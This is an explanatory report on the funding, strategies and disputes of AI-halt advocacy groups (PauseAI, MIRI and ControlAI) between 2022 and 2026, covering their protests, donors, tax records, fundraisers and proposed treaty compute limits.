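PauseAI's own protests have been small. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past technology companies' offices in London. PauseAI UK called it the largest protest ever to focus only on the risks of AI, but about half the crowd was brought by its co-organiser, Pull the Plug, a group concerned with present harms. The following month Elmore spoke at a protest over the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's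 *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

PauseAI UK replies that attendance at its protests has been doubling roughly every seven months, and it imagines a future march of a million people. At that rate, growing from 300 people to a million would take nearly seven years, and many of PauseAI's supporters doubt that the world has that long. PauseAI UK argues that a serious but survivable AI accident could suddenly bring people out to protest, provided that an organisation already exists to receive them. That is a reasonable argument for funding a small organisation now, but donors cannot test it until such an accident happens.

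The group also points to political results. In August 2025, PauseAI UK persuaded more than 60 British politicians to sign an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. DeepMind had not given the UK AI Security Institute early access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A couple of months after the letter, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. PauseAI US volunteers wrote to senators about the proposed ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then rejected by 99 votes to 1. Many other groups also opposed the ban, and the wide margin suggests PauseAI US did not decide the outcome.

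PauseAI Global's strongest argument is that acting on AI risk hurts politicians politically if no voters seem to care, even when organisations such as ControlAI and MIRI have privately convinced them that AI is dangerous. At PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. On this view, protests and waves of repetitive letters matter mainly because they show that organised voters exist. Donors who already pay for briefings and draft treaties could therefore see PauseAI as making that work more effective.

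Elmore also says that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout, which they had helped cause, as a reason to dismiss a pause. She argues that a campaign can succeed without winning a full international halt, because public support for a pause can make weaker safety measures easier to pass.

### Disputes over conduct

Critics have also objected to how the campaigners behave. In one early dispute, a critic objected to how Elmore had handled an inaccurate description of a protest and wanted the effective altruism community to find ways to restrain such action. Elmore replied in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that she had made "a very unfortunate mistake" and had tried hard to fix it. She had relied on volunteers to check her text and decided that her first employee would review all communications.

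Later complaints were mostly about Elmore's attacks on people who work for AI companies or associate with them. She believes that working for these companies is wrong and that polite criticism is too easy to ignore. She has also called for trials of AI developers modelled on those of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. Some people in AI safety took this as a call for state violence, while others replied that fair trials are how a society avoids violence.

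Elmore's approach may both help and hurt fundraising. She has argued that publicly criticising individuals brings in donations and recruits, and a sympathetic reader thought her bluntness appealed to people disillusioned with effective altruism. Others, including some who wanted a pause, said it drove them away. PauseAI US has not published figures that would show which effect is larger.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

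On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors and threatened to burn the building down. Reporters soon found that he had posted on PauseAI's public Discord chat server.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". It had found 34 messages from the suspect over two years, none of them an explicit call for violence. In December 2025 he wrote that "it's time to actually act". Elmore said the suspect had never had an official role, and that the server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise. She was on her way to a peaceful demonstration in Washington when the attack happened.

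Goldman also reported on Stop AI, whose two founders had belonged to PauseAI until Elmore expelled them for wanting to engage in civil disobedience. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that one of these founders had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year and remains committed to nonviolence. Elmore's decision to expel them supports PauseAI's claim that it enforces its rules, although most of the public probably won't distinguish between the two groups.

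Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both, accepted that Elmore never advocated violence but argued that constant talk of extinction can radicalise anxious young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that ask for regulation with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring people's concerns could itself feed extremism. A few dozen messages are weak evidence of what influenced the suspect. But Weiss-Blatt's worry does not depend on this case, because a movement that tells people they may soon die will attract some who are unstable.

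In its plans, PauseAI Global treats being associated with violence as one of the main dangers it faces, one that could be catastrophic for the movement unless the group responds quickly. It therefore promises to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence and to refuse alliances with them. It also argues that a peaceful movement gives frightened people something useful to do. This is plausible, but neither PauseAI nor its critics can count the attacks that a movement prevents or encourages.

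FLI still publicly supported PauseAI US after the attack. It published its grant to the group on 12 May, a month later, though it may have chosen the grant before the attack.

SFF may have been more cautious. In the online discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one commenter claimed that SFF had blocked all funding for advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence, and had told PauseAI Global it was ineligible for this reason. The ban supposedly covered even jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. SFF has not confirmed this, and the commenter did not say when it happened. If the claim is right, SFF had changed its policy considerably, since it had earlier funded both PauseAI organisations and MIRI.

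### The break between Global and US

When PauseAI Global appealed for money in June 2026, a reader objected that the appeal said almost nothing about PauseAI US, and that donors could not judge one organization without knowing about the other. A Global staff member promised a fuller account, but said including it would have made an already long appeal harder to follow.

Around the start of September, PauseAI Global announced that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. Its stated reason was that its principles allow criticism of harmful actions but not attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It said it still wanted to work with supporters in the United States.

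Yudkowsky backed the decision, though not all of the reasoning behind it. He thought PauseAI Global had legitimate reasons for breaking with the American group and said that in its position he would probably change his organisation's name to do so. Several people who disliked Elmore's conduct still thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a form of violence. One argued that a campaign against dangerous companies must be free to say that their leaders are untrustworthy. Another suggested that organisations should stick to facts they can check and leave judgments of character to individuals.

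The commenter who described SFF's refusal suspected that money had shaped the new rule. In the commenter's view, large funders and their political allies were angry with PauseAI Global, partly because of PauseAI US, and it had become anxious about upsetting them. This is speculation, but the announcement came about a month before PauseAI Global expected to run out of money, when it had good reason to reassure potential donors.

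PauseAI US could lose more funding because of the break. One participant in the discussion predicted that it might close for lack of money, since many potential donors already disliked Elmore's behavior. In mid-September, the blogger Scott Alexander took PauseAI Global's side on Astral Codex Ten but still included PauseAI US among three options for Americans who wanted to join the movement. He wrote that they could ask Global about its plans to expand into the United States, put up with the faults of PauseAI US, or join a smaller group called StopTheRace.

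## MIRI's turn to an international halt and the donors who paid for it, 2022 to 2026

Unlike PauseAI, which had to look for funding after it made its demand, MIRI had money before it began campaigning. It started 2022 with $29.6 million and a research programme in which its leaders had largely lost faith. Over the next four years it drew down about two-thirds of that sum as it turned to campaigning for an international halt.

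### Why MIRI put research second

MIRI's last big research effort began in 2017 and relied more on engineering than its earlier theoretical work did. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky were no longer hopeful enough about it to make it their main work. Malo Bourgon recalls in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he did not see a way out "through hard work alone".

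Bourgon, who became chief executive in autumn 2023, published the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time but had become a little more hopeful that governments might act. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median guess was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Politicians and the public were also taking talk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement calling the risk a global priority. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was.

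MIRI's first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from reckless or malicious users. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described this as stopping "for a very long time". Public communication was meant to help secure the agreement, and technical research was MIRI's lowest priority. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Like PauseAI UK, MIRI thought early groundwork might prove useful after a serious but survivable accident.

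Bourgon told donors that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. MIRI did not want a permanent ban, because it thought it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should first make themselves more intelligent, for example by copying human minds into computers, and then return to the alignment problem. One reader objected that such technology was many decades away.

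Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. In a footnote to the strategy, one staff member argued that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. This person wanted technical work that could support safety standards, and expected more from persuading AI companies and scientists than from legislation in the next one to three years. A commenter predicted that MIRI would fail to gain much political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. Others asked how an institute that had hired people for mathematics would learn to do politics.

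### The book and the draft agreement

MIRI spent 2024 mostly on hiring and training, and outsiders saw little of it. When Roko, an EA Forum user, brought up MIRI's activities, a member of its communications team replied that 2024 looked quiet largely because MIRI was working on changing direction. The team member added that MIRI also did some work in Washington, within the limits on a 501(c)(3).

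By the end of 2025 MIRI had about seven people in communications, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a Technical Governance Team that studied how governments could carry out a halt. The team's hires that year included a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council. The team commented on proposed rules, briefed officials and took part in the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

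*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. It argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Endorsers included the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Steve Bannon and Whoopi Goldberg. Reviewers were divided. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but it has not named them, and it admits that it is too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned, so donors in effect covered the loss.

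MIRI published a draft treaty on the book's website and then developed it into a longer agreement. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how many arithmetic operations an AI training run can use. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be banned, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. To enforce the limits, governments would track down AI chips, send inspectors to watch how owners use them, and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The agreement, which might last for decades, also prohibits some AI research because better algorithms could produce dangerous models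 within the limit.

Most of this is not legally lobbying, which helps explain why a charity could do it. Bourgon said that MIRI's charitable status somewhat limited its policy work and that it worked closely with organisations that were freer to advocate. If MIRI elected the fixed limits on lobbying, it could spend at most $550,000 on lobbying at its planned 2026 budget of $8 million. Additional donations would pay for more research, staff and publicity, but relatively little extra lobbying on particular bills.

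### Four years on old gifts

ProPublica's copies of MIRI's tax returns show how little of the new strategy's cost came from new donors.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $25.8m | $6.8m | $29.6m |
| 2022 | $1.6m | $5.3m | $23.8m |
| 2023 | $1.2m | $6.9m | $19.7m |
| 2024 | $0.6m | $6.5m | $15.2m |

Contributions covered 18 percent of MIRI's spending from 2022 to 2024, and only 9 percent in 2024. Investment income and asset sales brought in another $1.8 million. MIRI's net assets fell by $2.4 million more than its deficit in 2022, a bad year for markets, and by less than its deficits in the next two years, probably because it kept most of its reserves in stocks and bonds.

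Much of the money came from the anonymous cryptocurrency investor who had given MIRI the MKR tokens in May 2021. If MIRI spent the full $2.5 million that the gift's terms allowed each year, the investor paid for 40 percent of its spending from 2022 to 2024. For 2025, when the last $5.6 million became available and MIRI expected to spend $7.1 million, the share would be almost 80 percent, bringing the four-year share to about half. These are upper estimates because MIRI has not said which reserves it spent first, but probably no other donor contributed as much to the change of strategy. The investor gave the tokens before MIRI had decided to campaign and has not said publicly whether they approve of this use.

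MIRI had planned to ask for money in 2024 but decided against it because, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. Its tax return shows somewhat higher spending than it had projected. MIRI said it did not know how many of the people who had paid for alignment research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, because the case for it was simpler and less technical and the public had begun to hear about the risk of human extinction from AI. If funding proved harder to raise, MIRI said, it would have to scale back drastically.

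MIRI had two years of reserves, so it could set up the new teams and produce the book before finding out whether donors would fund its campaign for a halt. New organisations rarely have such reserves, and PauseAI did not.

### The December 2025 fundraiser

MIRI's first fundraiser since 2019 had a target of $6 million, of which it hoped to get $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF. MIRI tries to keep two years of spending in reserve, which meant $16 million at $8 million a year. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million, enough for 15 months without new money. It also set a stretch target of $10 million, which would pay for faster hiring and more experiments.

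MIRI's planned budget for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations, and $2.3 million for research, mostly by the governance team. MIRI wanted to hire people to follow AI news and coordinate responses to it, keep in touch with allies and journalists, and measure which arguments worked. It intended to produce less new material that year and to help other people use what it already had.

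MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser raised $1,802,437 from about 350 donors. Matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target. Donors had given only $514,853 before Christmas Day. The other 71 percent of their donations arrived in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on 31 December.

| Donors | Number | Share of money | Average gift |
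|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | about $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | about $3,500 |
| All | about 350 | 100% | about $5,150 |

The averages are rough because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person. They also don't show how widely gifts varied, with about 50 people giving around $5,000 or more. The donors MIRI thanked by name included Blake Borgeson and Edwin Evans, both on its board according to its latest return.

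These figures are a partial answer to the question MIRI had been asking since 2024. At least 155 earlier supporters were willing to pay for a campaign, and they gave about twice as much each as the new donors. They were still a fraction of MIRI's former base, since the December 2017 drive alone had 358 donors and many more people had given over the years. More than half of the 2025 donors were new, which is probably the best evidence that the book brought in supporters, but they gave less than $700,000, about a month's budget.

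MIRI called the total its strongest fundraising outcome ever, which is true only if SFF's money is counted. In December 2017 MIRI raised $2.5 million, about $300,000 of which came from the poker players' match. The remaining $2.2 million or so is more than donors other than SFF gave in 2025, even before adjusting for inflation. Two-thirds of the 2017 money was in cryptocurrency, at the top of a boom.

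MIRI suggested in a footnote that weak cryptocurrency prices in the last quarter of 2025 might have reduced gifts. This fits its history, since contributions rose sharply in 2017 and 2021, when prices soared. But MIRI has not published how much of the 2025 money was in cryptocurrency, and other differences from 2017 might matter as much. For instance, donors who liked mathematical research may not have wanted to pay for publicity, and some of the people who became rich in 2017 had already given large sums.

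### Whether the match brought in extra money

SFF promised to match, dollar for dollar, roughly the first $1.6 million that other donors gave MIRI by 31 December. MIRI would have lost any part of the pledge that those donations didn't match. The pledge was large for SFF, which had given MIRI nearly $900,000 in total by July 2022, a small fraction of what Open Philanthropy had given.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, made up of $1,392,000 in matching funds and a $215,000 speculation grant. In its appeal, MIRI described the whole sum as conditional on outside donations. Some speculation grants that year were conditional, but it is not clear whether this one was. If it was not, only about $1.4 million depended on outside donations.

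Donors have good reason to be suspicious of donation matches. In *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, the blogger jefftk (2015) describes a foundation that finds a charity with a $5 million funding gap and offers to match donations up to $2.5 million, but plans to fill whatever gap is left. If the public gives $100,000, the foundation matches it and later adds $4.8 million. If the public gives $1 million, the foundation matches it and later adds $3 million. The charity gets $5 million in both cases, so the donors have only saved the foundation money.

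SFF's match was better than this. A part-time SFF staff member said in an online discussion of the appeal that any unclaimed money would go back to Tallinn. The same person guessed that without a match, SFF would have given MIRI somewhat less, but not a lot less. If that guess is right, the match added little to SFF's own support for MIRI, and most of its benefit had to come from persuading others to give.

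The match may have prompted some of these gifts, but their timing doesn't prove it. The match expired at the end of the American tax year, when many people donate anyway. Donors who itemise had another reason to give before the end of 2025, because Congress had made deductions less generous from January 2026. MIRI thinks many donors gave at the end to secure the match, which is plausible because on Christmas Eve it still needed more than $1 million to claim the full amount. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar appeals with and without a match.

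A gift from an individual donor in mid-December would bring in SFF money only if MIRI was otherwise going to fall short. A donor who put the chance of that at 70 percent could count a $1,000 gift as worth about $1,700 to MIRI. Donors eventually gave about $200,000 more than the match required, so no single gift smaller than that changed SFF's payment. Nobody knew this at the time. MIRI's first count in January was only just over $1.6 million, and the total rose as it reconciled pledges, late cheques and employers' contributions.

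Even a match that works may only move money from one cause to another. Tallinn would probably have given unclaimed funds to something else, so a donor gained from triggering the match only if MIRI was a better use of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also hoped to learn from other donors how much a grantee should receive, and the chance that a match would go unclaimed helped with this.

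The recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) seem to have thought that MIRI did not need much more from Tallinn. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates how they would have divided a larger budget. They would have given MIRI $30,000 of an extra $5 million, or $160,000 of an extra $15 million. The latter is about 1 percent, while MIRI received nearly 5 percent of the main round. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, would have received $1.2 million of the extra $15 million. MIRI was therefore asking the public for $4.4 million when SFF's recommenders placed a fairly low value on further gifts to it, although they may have assumed that the public would supply the rest.

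### Donors who wanted budgets and results

On the EA Forum, one reader of the appeal asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the past several years. The reader thought an organisation that had kept much of its research secret could reasonably raise money from large private donors, but had a poor basis for asking the public.

A MIRI employee replied that MIRI published no exhaustive list because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. Secrecy was not the reason. Some donors were happy to fund such experiments, but the employee agreed that those who wanted to buy a specific product should give MIRI less.

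The reader was not satisfied, and pointed out that other charities whose projects change still tell funders which ones succeeded and what they cost. When pressed for examples, the employee named the book and the earlier Agent Foundations research as clear successes, and said the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee could not offer a way to predict future projects from past ones, because MIRI planned to try things it had never done.

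MIRI's finances were more open than the criticism suggests, since its tax returns are public and it had published a forecast for 2026 divided into staff and other costs. But neither the returns nor the forecast shows what a project cost or achieved. MIRI's evidence of success was mainly sales rankings, endorsements, audience figures and private remarks by politicians. These show that the book attracted attention, but not that a halt became more likely. MIRI planned to hire someone to measure the effect of its communications, which suggests that it also recognized this problem. Any campaign for a treaty that does not yet exist has the same difficulty, so donors who insist on measured results will usually fund something else.

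A critic questioned whether Yudkowsky understood deep learning well enough to be so confident, and complained that MIRI responded badly to criticism, a serious fault in an organisation that now depends on persuasion. The employee answered that MIRI's argument rested on how powerful a system was and how precisely anyone could set its goals, not on the method used to build it. The critic also mentioned Yudkowsky's pay. It rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $599,970 in 2024, when it made up 9 percent of MIRI's spending. MIRI had paid another employee about as much in 2021.

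MIRI missed its fundraising target. It said it had been highly uncertain what to expect after six years without a fundraiser and found the response encouraging. It had expected to spend much of 2026 asking for more money, but two donors made that unnecessary.

### The gifts of early 2026

In January 2026 an anonymous donor approached MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, which by MIRI's first count was about $2.8 million short of its target. The offer makes the effect of the December gifts harder to judge. If this donor would have covered any shortfall, the small donors' gifts partly saved a richer donor money, much as in jefftk's example. But the donor may have acted only because 350 other people had given first.

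Dustin Moskovitz's gift of $10 million followed shortly afterwards. Together with the fundraiser, the two gifts brought in $16.3 million.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 | 18% |
| About 350 fundraiser donors | $1,802,437 | 11% |
| SFF match | $1,600,000 | 10% |
| Total | $16,302,437 | 100% |

Two people gave 79 percent of the total, and including Tallinn, whose money SFF was distributing, raises the share to 89 percent. Within weeks, the donations had eliminated a shortfall that would have forced MIRI to choose between hiring and saving. MIRI said it had roughly tripled its reserves. The new money plus the $10 million it had expected to hold comes to about $26 million, enough for a little over three years at the budget planned for 2026.

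Moskovitz's gift appears to be the second-largest single donation in MIRI's history, after the MKR tokens. His fortune had also paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants between 2016 and 2020. Together, these sums probably make him MIRI's largest source of money ever, ahead of any cryptocurrency donor.

### What Moskovitz's gift shows

MIRI thanked Moskovitz but gave no reasons for his gift, and its announcement does not mention Coefficient Giving. It is therefore not known whether Coefficient Giving's staff investigated or recommended the donation.

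The limited evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy's staff did not advise on Moskovitz's grant in the usual way. MIRI credited the earlier grants to Open Philanthropy, but credited this one to Moskovitz by name. In April 2026, MIRI's list of top contributors still put Open Philanthropy's total at $15.9 million, which is too low to include both the earlier grants and another $10 million. However, MIRI may have been slow to update the list, and staff can advise a donor informally without recording a grant.

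MIRI also has not said which account the money came from. Moskovitz could have used his own funds, Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund, and people often describe money from any of these as a gift from the person. Cari Tuna also has a say in Good Ventures, so a grant from the foundation would show that both of them accepted it, while a donation from his personal money would show only what he wanted.

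The $10 million gift was more than MIRI planned to spend in 2026. For Moskovitz, it was about 0.05 percent of the $21 billion that he and Good Ventures held, and less than 2 percent of what the couple gave away in fiscal 2025. Someone that wealthy can give this much as a hedge, without believing that a halt is the best policy or even a likely one.

Moskovitz could also have liked parts of MIRI's work without wanting the whole agreement. Its research on tracking chips would be useful to governments that only wanted the option of stopping later. Its book informs the public about a danger that his other grantees also study. MIRI's announcement mentioned no restriction on the gift, so MIRI can use the money to campaign for a halt whatever he had in mind. Anyone who gives MIRI unrestricted money now knows its main demand, which Open Philanthropy could not have known in 2020.

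The gift weakens the idea that concern for his reputation kept him away from halt advocacy. He let MIRI publish his name beside the largest of its new donations, despite the controversy over Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME. Either he worried less about his reputation by then, or he thought the cause was worth some damage to it.

MIRI had also changed in ways that addressed Open Philanthropy's objections from 2016. The reviewers had mainly doubted the value of MIRI's theoretical research, which by 2026 was a small part of its work. They had also worried that its blunt manner put experts off, but the book had since won praise from Bernanke and Yoshua Bengio. Someone who agreed with every criticism in the 2016 review could still have supported MIRI ten years later. In that case, the gift would reflect a judgment about MIRI and need not imply support for protest groups or lobbyists.

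None of this amounts to a new policy at Coefficient Giving. A policy change would probably have led to published grants to several halt campaigns, or an invitation for them to apply. Its large October 2026 grant went to Epoch AI, not to a campaign. If the $10 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation will have to list it on its 2026 tax return, which will probably not be public before late 2027. If it came from Moskovitz's own account or a donor-advised fund, no public tax return will show that he gave it.

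## ControlAI's backers and its request for $50 million a year, 2023 to 2026

ControlAI has asked for far more money than MIRI or PauseAI, and has published much less about the money it already has. In April 2026 it told potential donors that about $50 million a year would give it a chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence. That is about six times what MIRI planned to spend in 2026, and more than FLI spent in 2025, including FLI's grants.

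### From Conjecture to a single demand

ControlAI grew out of Conjecture, a British AI safety company. Andrea Miotti led Conjecture's work on strategy and governance before founding ControlAI in October 2023. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, helped him set it up. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's former chief executive, now runs ControlAI's American branch from Washington.

The new group campaigned on several subjects at first. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments*, a submission to the White House, mentions recommendations for the British government's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, criticism of the European Union's draft AI Act, and work against deepfakes, which are AI-made images or recordings that imitate real people. In October 2024 Miotti published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan for preventing superintelligence, and by the end of the year ControlAI was working only on that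 goal.

In their April 2026 appeal, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour defend the deepfake campaign as sincere but explain why they would not repeat it. They think the environmental movement achieved little because it welcomed anyone who felt warmly about the environment, and so ended up opposing useful measures such as nuclear power. ControlAI's leaders now count it as a failure if staff spend time on job losses or autonomous weapons.

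A critic has accused ControlAI's leaders of deception and of deliberately blurring extinction risk with other concerns. Miotti replied with a list of speeches, articles and parliamentary testimony about extinction going back to September 2023, and asked for specific examples. He also said that Oliver Habryka, who helped design SFF's grant process, had made vague accusations against ControlAI for years. The list shows that ControlAI's leaders talked openly about extinction from the start, although in its first year the group also campaigned on issues it would now consider distractions.

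### What the records show about its funders

ControlAI does not name its funders on its website. Its British company, registered in August 2023 as Secure Future Research Ltd, files the brief accounts that British law allows for very small companies. These accounts do not show income or donors.

Germany's lobbying register requires more disclosure. ControlAI's American arm signed up in January 2026, and its entry with the German parliament (Bundestag, 2026) reports between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations from February to December 2025. The entry names one large donor, Secure Future Research, which gave the money for general purposes. ControlAI's British company is also called Secure Future Research, so the money almost certainly came from ControlAI itself, and the entry doesn't identify any outside donor. It reports no spending on lobbying in Germany and doesn't cover lobbying in Washington.

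The American arm's tax return for 2025 will not help much either, because the public copy can leave out donors' names.

Jaan Tallinn, who also holds shares in Anthropic, appears to be the only outside funder publicly named. Press reports in September 2026 described him as a supporter but gave no amount or date, and neither the German register nor SFF's 2025 list connects him to ControlAI. SFF's list omits some recommendations, and Tallinn can also give money personally, so it is impossible to say how much of ControlAI's work he funds.

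The total is also unknown. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, which suggests a budget of a few million dollars, depending on how much it spent on advertising.

### Why it asks only for large gifts

ControlAI invites foundations, major donors and individuals who might give $100,000 or more to get in touch. It asks individuals not to give if the gift would significantly affect their finances. It tells everyone else that it is "currently not set up to receive smaller donations" and suggests applying for a job instead.

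This is an administrative reason. Five hundred gifts of $100,000 would supply $50 million, but at the average size of gifts to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, ControlAI would need about 9,700 donors, nearly 28 times as many as MIRI had. ControlAI has 180,000 email subscribers, and about 2 percent of them respond when it asks them to contact a lawmaker. If the same share gave $15 a month, ControlAI would raise about $650,000 a year, just over 1 percent of its target. It would also need staff and systems to handle thousands of payments.

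One reader of the appeal argued that a mass movement should aim for hundreds of thousands of people giving $10 to $20 a month, because they would bring democratic legitimacy as well as money. A quarter of a million people giving $15 a month would provide $45 million a year, far more than any halt group has raised that way. Refusing small gifts leaves ControlAI dependent on a few rich people, whom it does not have to name, and makes it harder to convince politicians that the public is behind it.

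Donors get no tax relief in either country, since the British company also lacks charitable status. English law does not grant that status to bodies whose main purpose is to change the law. Without it, ControlAI is not subject to the limits on lobbying that charities face.

### From a briefing to a treaty

Miotti and colleagues work backwards from a treaty. Governments negotiate treaties through their executive branches, where officials rarely take a bold position by themselves. They respond to colleagues, advisers, family, the news, legislators, polls and the prospect of elections. If enough of these influences pushed towards a ban, it could become one of a country's main priorities. A strong enough group of such countries could then negotiate an agreement and put pressure on those that refused to join.

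The plan depends on many people understanding the specific risk of extinction. Officials would dismiss a demand from one small faction, and they would face heavy pressure to weaken any ban because it would mean giving up economic and military advantages. Miotti and colleagues think only people who understand that superintelligence could kill everyone will resist this pressure, and that a vague dislike of AI will produce weak laws.

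ControlAI compares its method to a company's sales funnel, in which staff measure how many people move from each step to the next. Its staff end each briefing by asking the lawmaker to publicly support a written statement. They then try to get the lawmaker to mention extinction risk or the prevention of superintelligence in a speech, an article or a major interview. ControlAI expects this to lead to hearings, debates and bills, and it expects each public supporter to make the next one easier to recruit. Because every early step is measured, it says, even a new graduate can work on improving it. Miotti and colleagues contrast this with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which MIRI cannot repeat every week.

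No government has agreed to the treaty ControlAI seeks, so its figures for briefings and signatures can't be used to estimate how often political interest leads to one. A company can calculate the equivalent rate for its sales funnel because it knows how many potential customers eventually buy something.

### What it had achieved by April 2026

The appeal reports more than 300 meetings with lawmakers. It claims results in three countries.

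| Country | Staff and time | Results ControlAI claims |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | A small team, little more than a year | Over 110 lawmakers supporting its statement, 21 public declarations, two debates in the House of Lords |
| Canada | One person, about half a year | 89 lawmakers briefed, several parliamentary hearings |
| United States | About one person, five months | 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices briefed |

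Elsewhere, the appeal gives the number of supporters as 120, and Miotti later put it at more than 130. Friedman (2025) reported that the total passed 100 in December 2025 and included members of the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. 110 supporters is therefore well under a tenth of the people who could have signed.

The signatures also show less support for a ban than they might seem to. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it asks the government only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, so a politician could sign it and still vote against a ban. The 21 declarations are better evidence, since ControlAI counts only those that follow one of its briefings and refer to extinction from AI or to preventing superintelligence.

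ControlAI also says half the British lawmakers it briefed later supported the statement. Those who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, so the rate may fall as it briefs the rest.

ControlAI's influence on the debates is easier to confirm. In the second debate, on 29 January 2026, Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In Canada, the witnesses at the hearings included Miotti, Leahy, MIRI's Malo Bourgon, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI. One ControlAI employee had helped to create these hearings, which gave several halt organisations a platform. Neither the debates nor the hearings led to a government commitment.

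### What $50 million would buy

Miotti and colleagues call $50 million a very rough estimate and say the right figure could be from $30 million to $80 million. The appeal describes what each part of the work would include.

| Work | With $50 million a year | In early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing Congress | About 18 full-time advocates | One or two |
| US state legislatures | About 6 staff in a few important states | Not stated |
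| Britain | More than three times the current effort | A small team |
| Other G7 countries and the EU | As much as it now does in Britain, in each | One person in Canada |
| Advertising in the US | About 2 billion views | About 200 million, including unpaid views |
| Supporters who contact lawmakers | 2 million | 180,000 email subscribers |

ControlAI would also organise local groups, draft laws for different countries, and hire one team to approach journalists, academics, religious leaders and other public figures. For another $5 million, it could place at least one advocate in many more countries.

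Advertising is the only item with a total price, $16 million. At the typical YouTube rate of $9 per thousand views, that buys about 1.8 billion views, close to the target of roughly 2 billion. But the appeal assumes that only 60 percent of the advertising budget goes to the United States. If the $16 million is the worldwide budget, the American share is $9.6 million, which buys about 1.1 billion views. If it covers only the United States, the worldwide budget would be nearly $27 million, more than half of the $50 million.

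ControlAI assumes that people must see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. At 800 million views, each American adult would see its advertisements about superintelligence only about three times, so it would concentrate on a tenth of adults and reach each of them about 30 times.

ControlAI would ask these supporters to write to their lawmakers. If all 2 million were American and 2 percent answered an appeal, Congress would hear from 40,000 people, or about 92 per House district. If 0.2 percent answered, it would hear from about nine per district. ControlAI therefore wants to focus on selected states, such as those that decide presidential elections.

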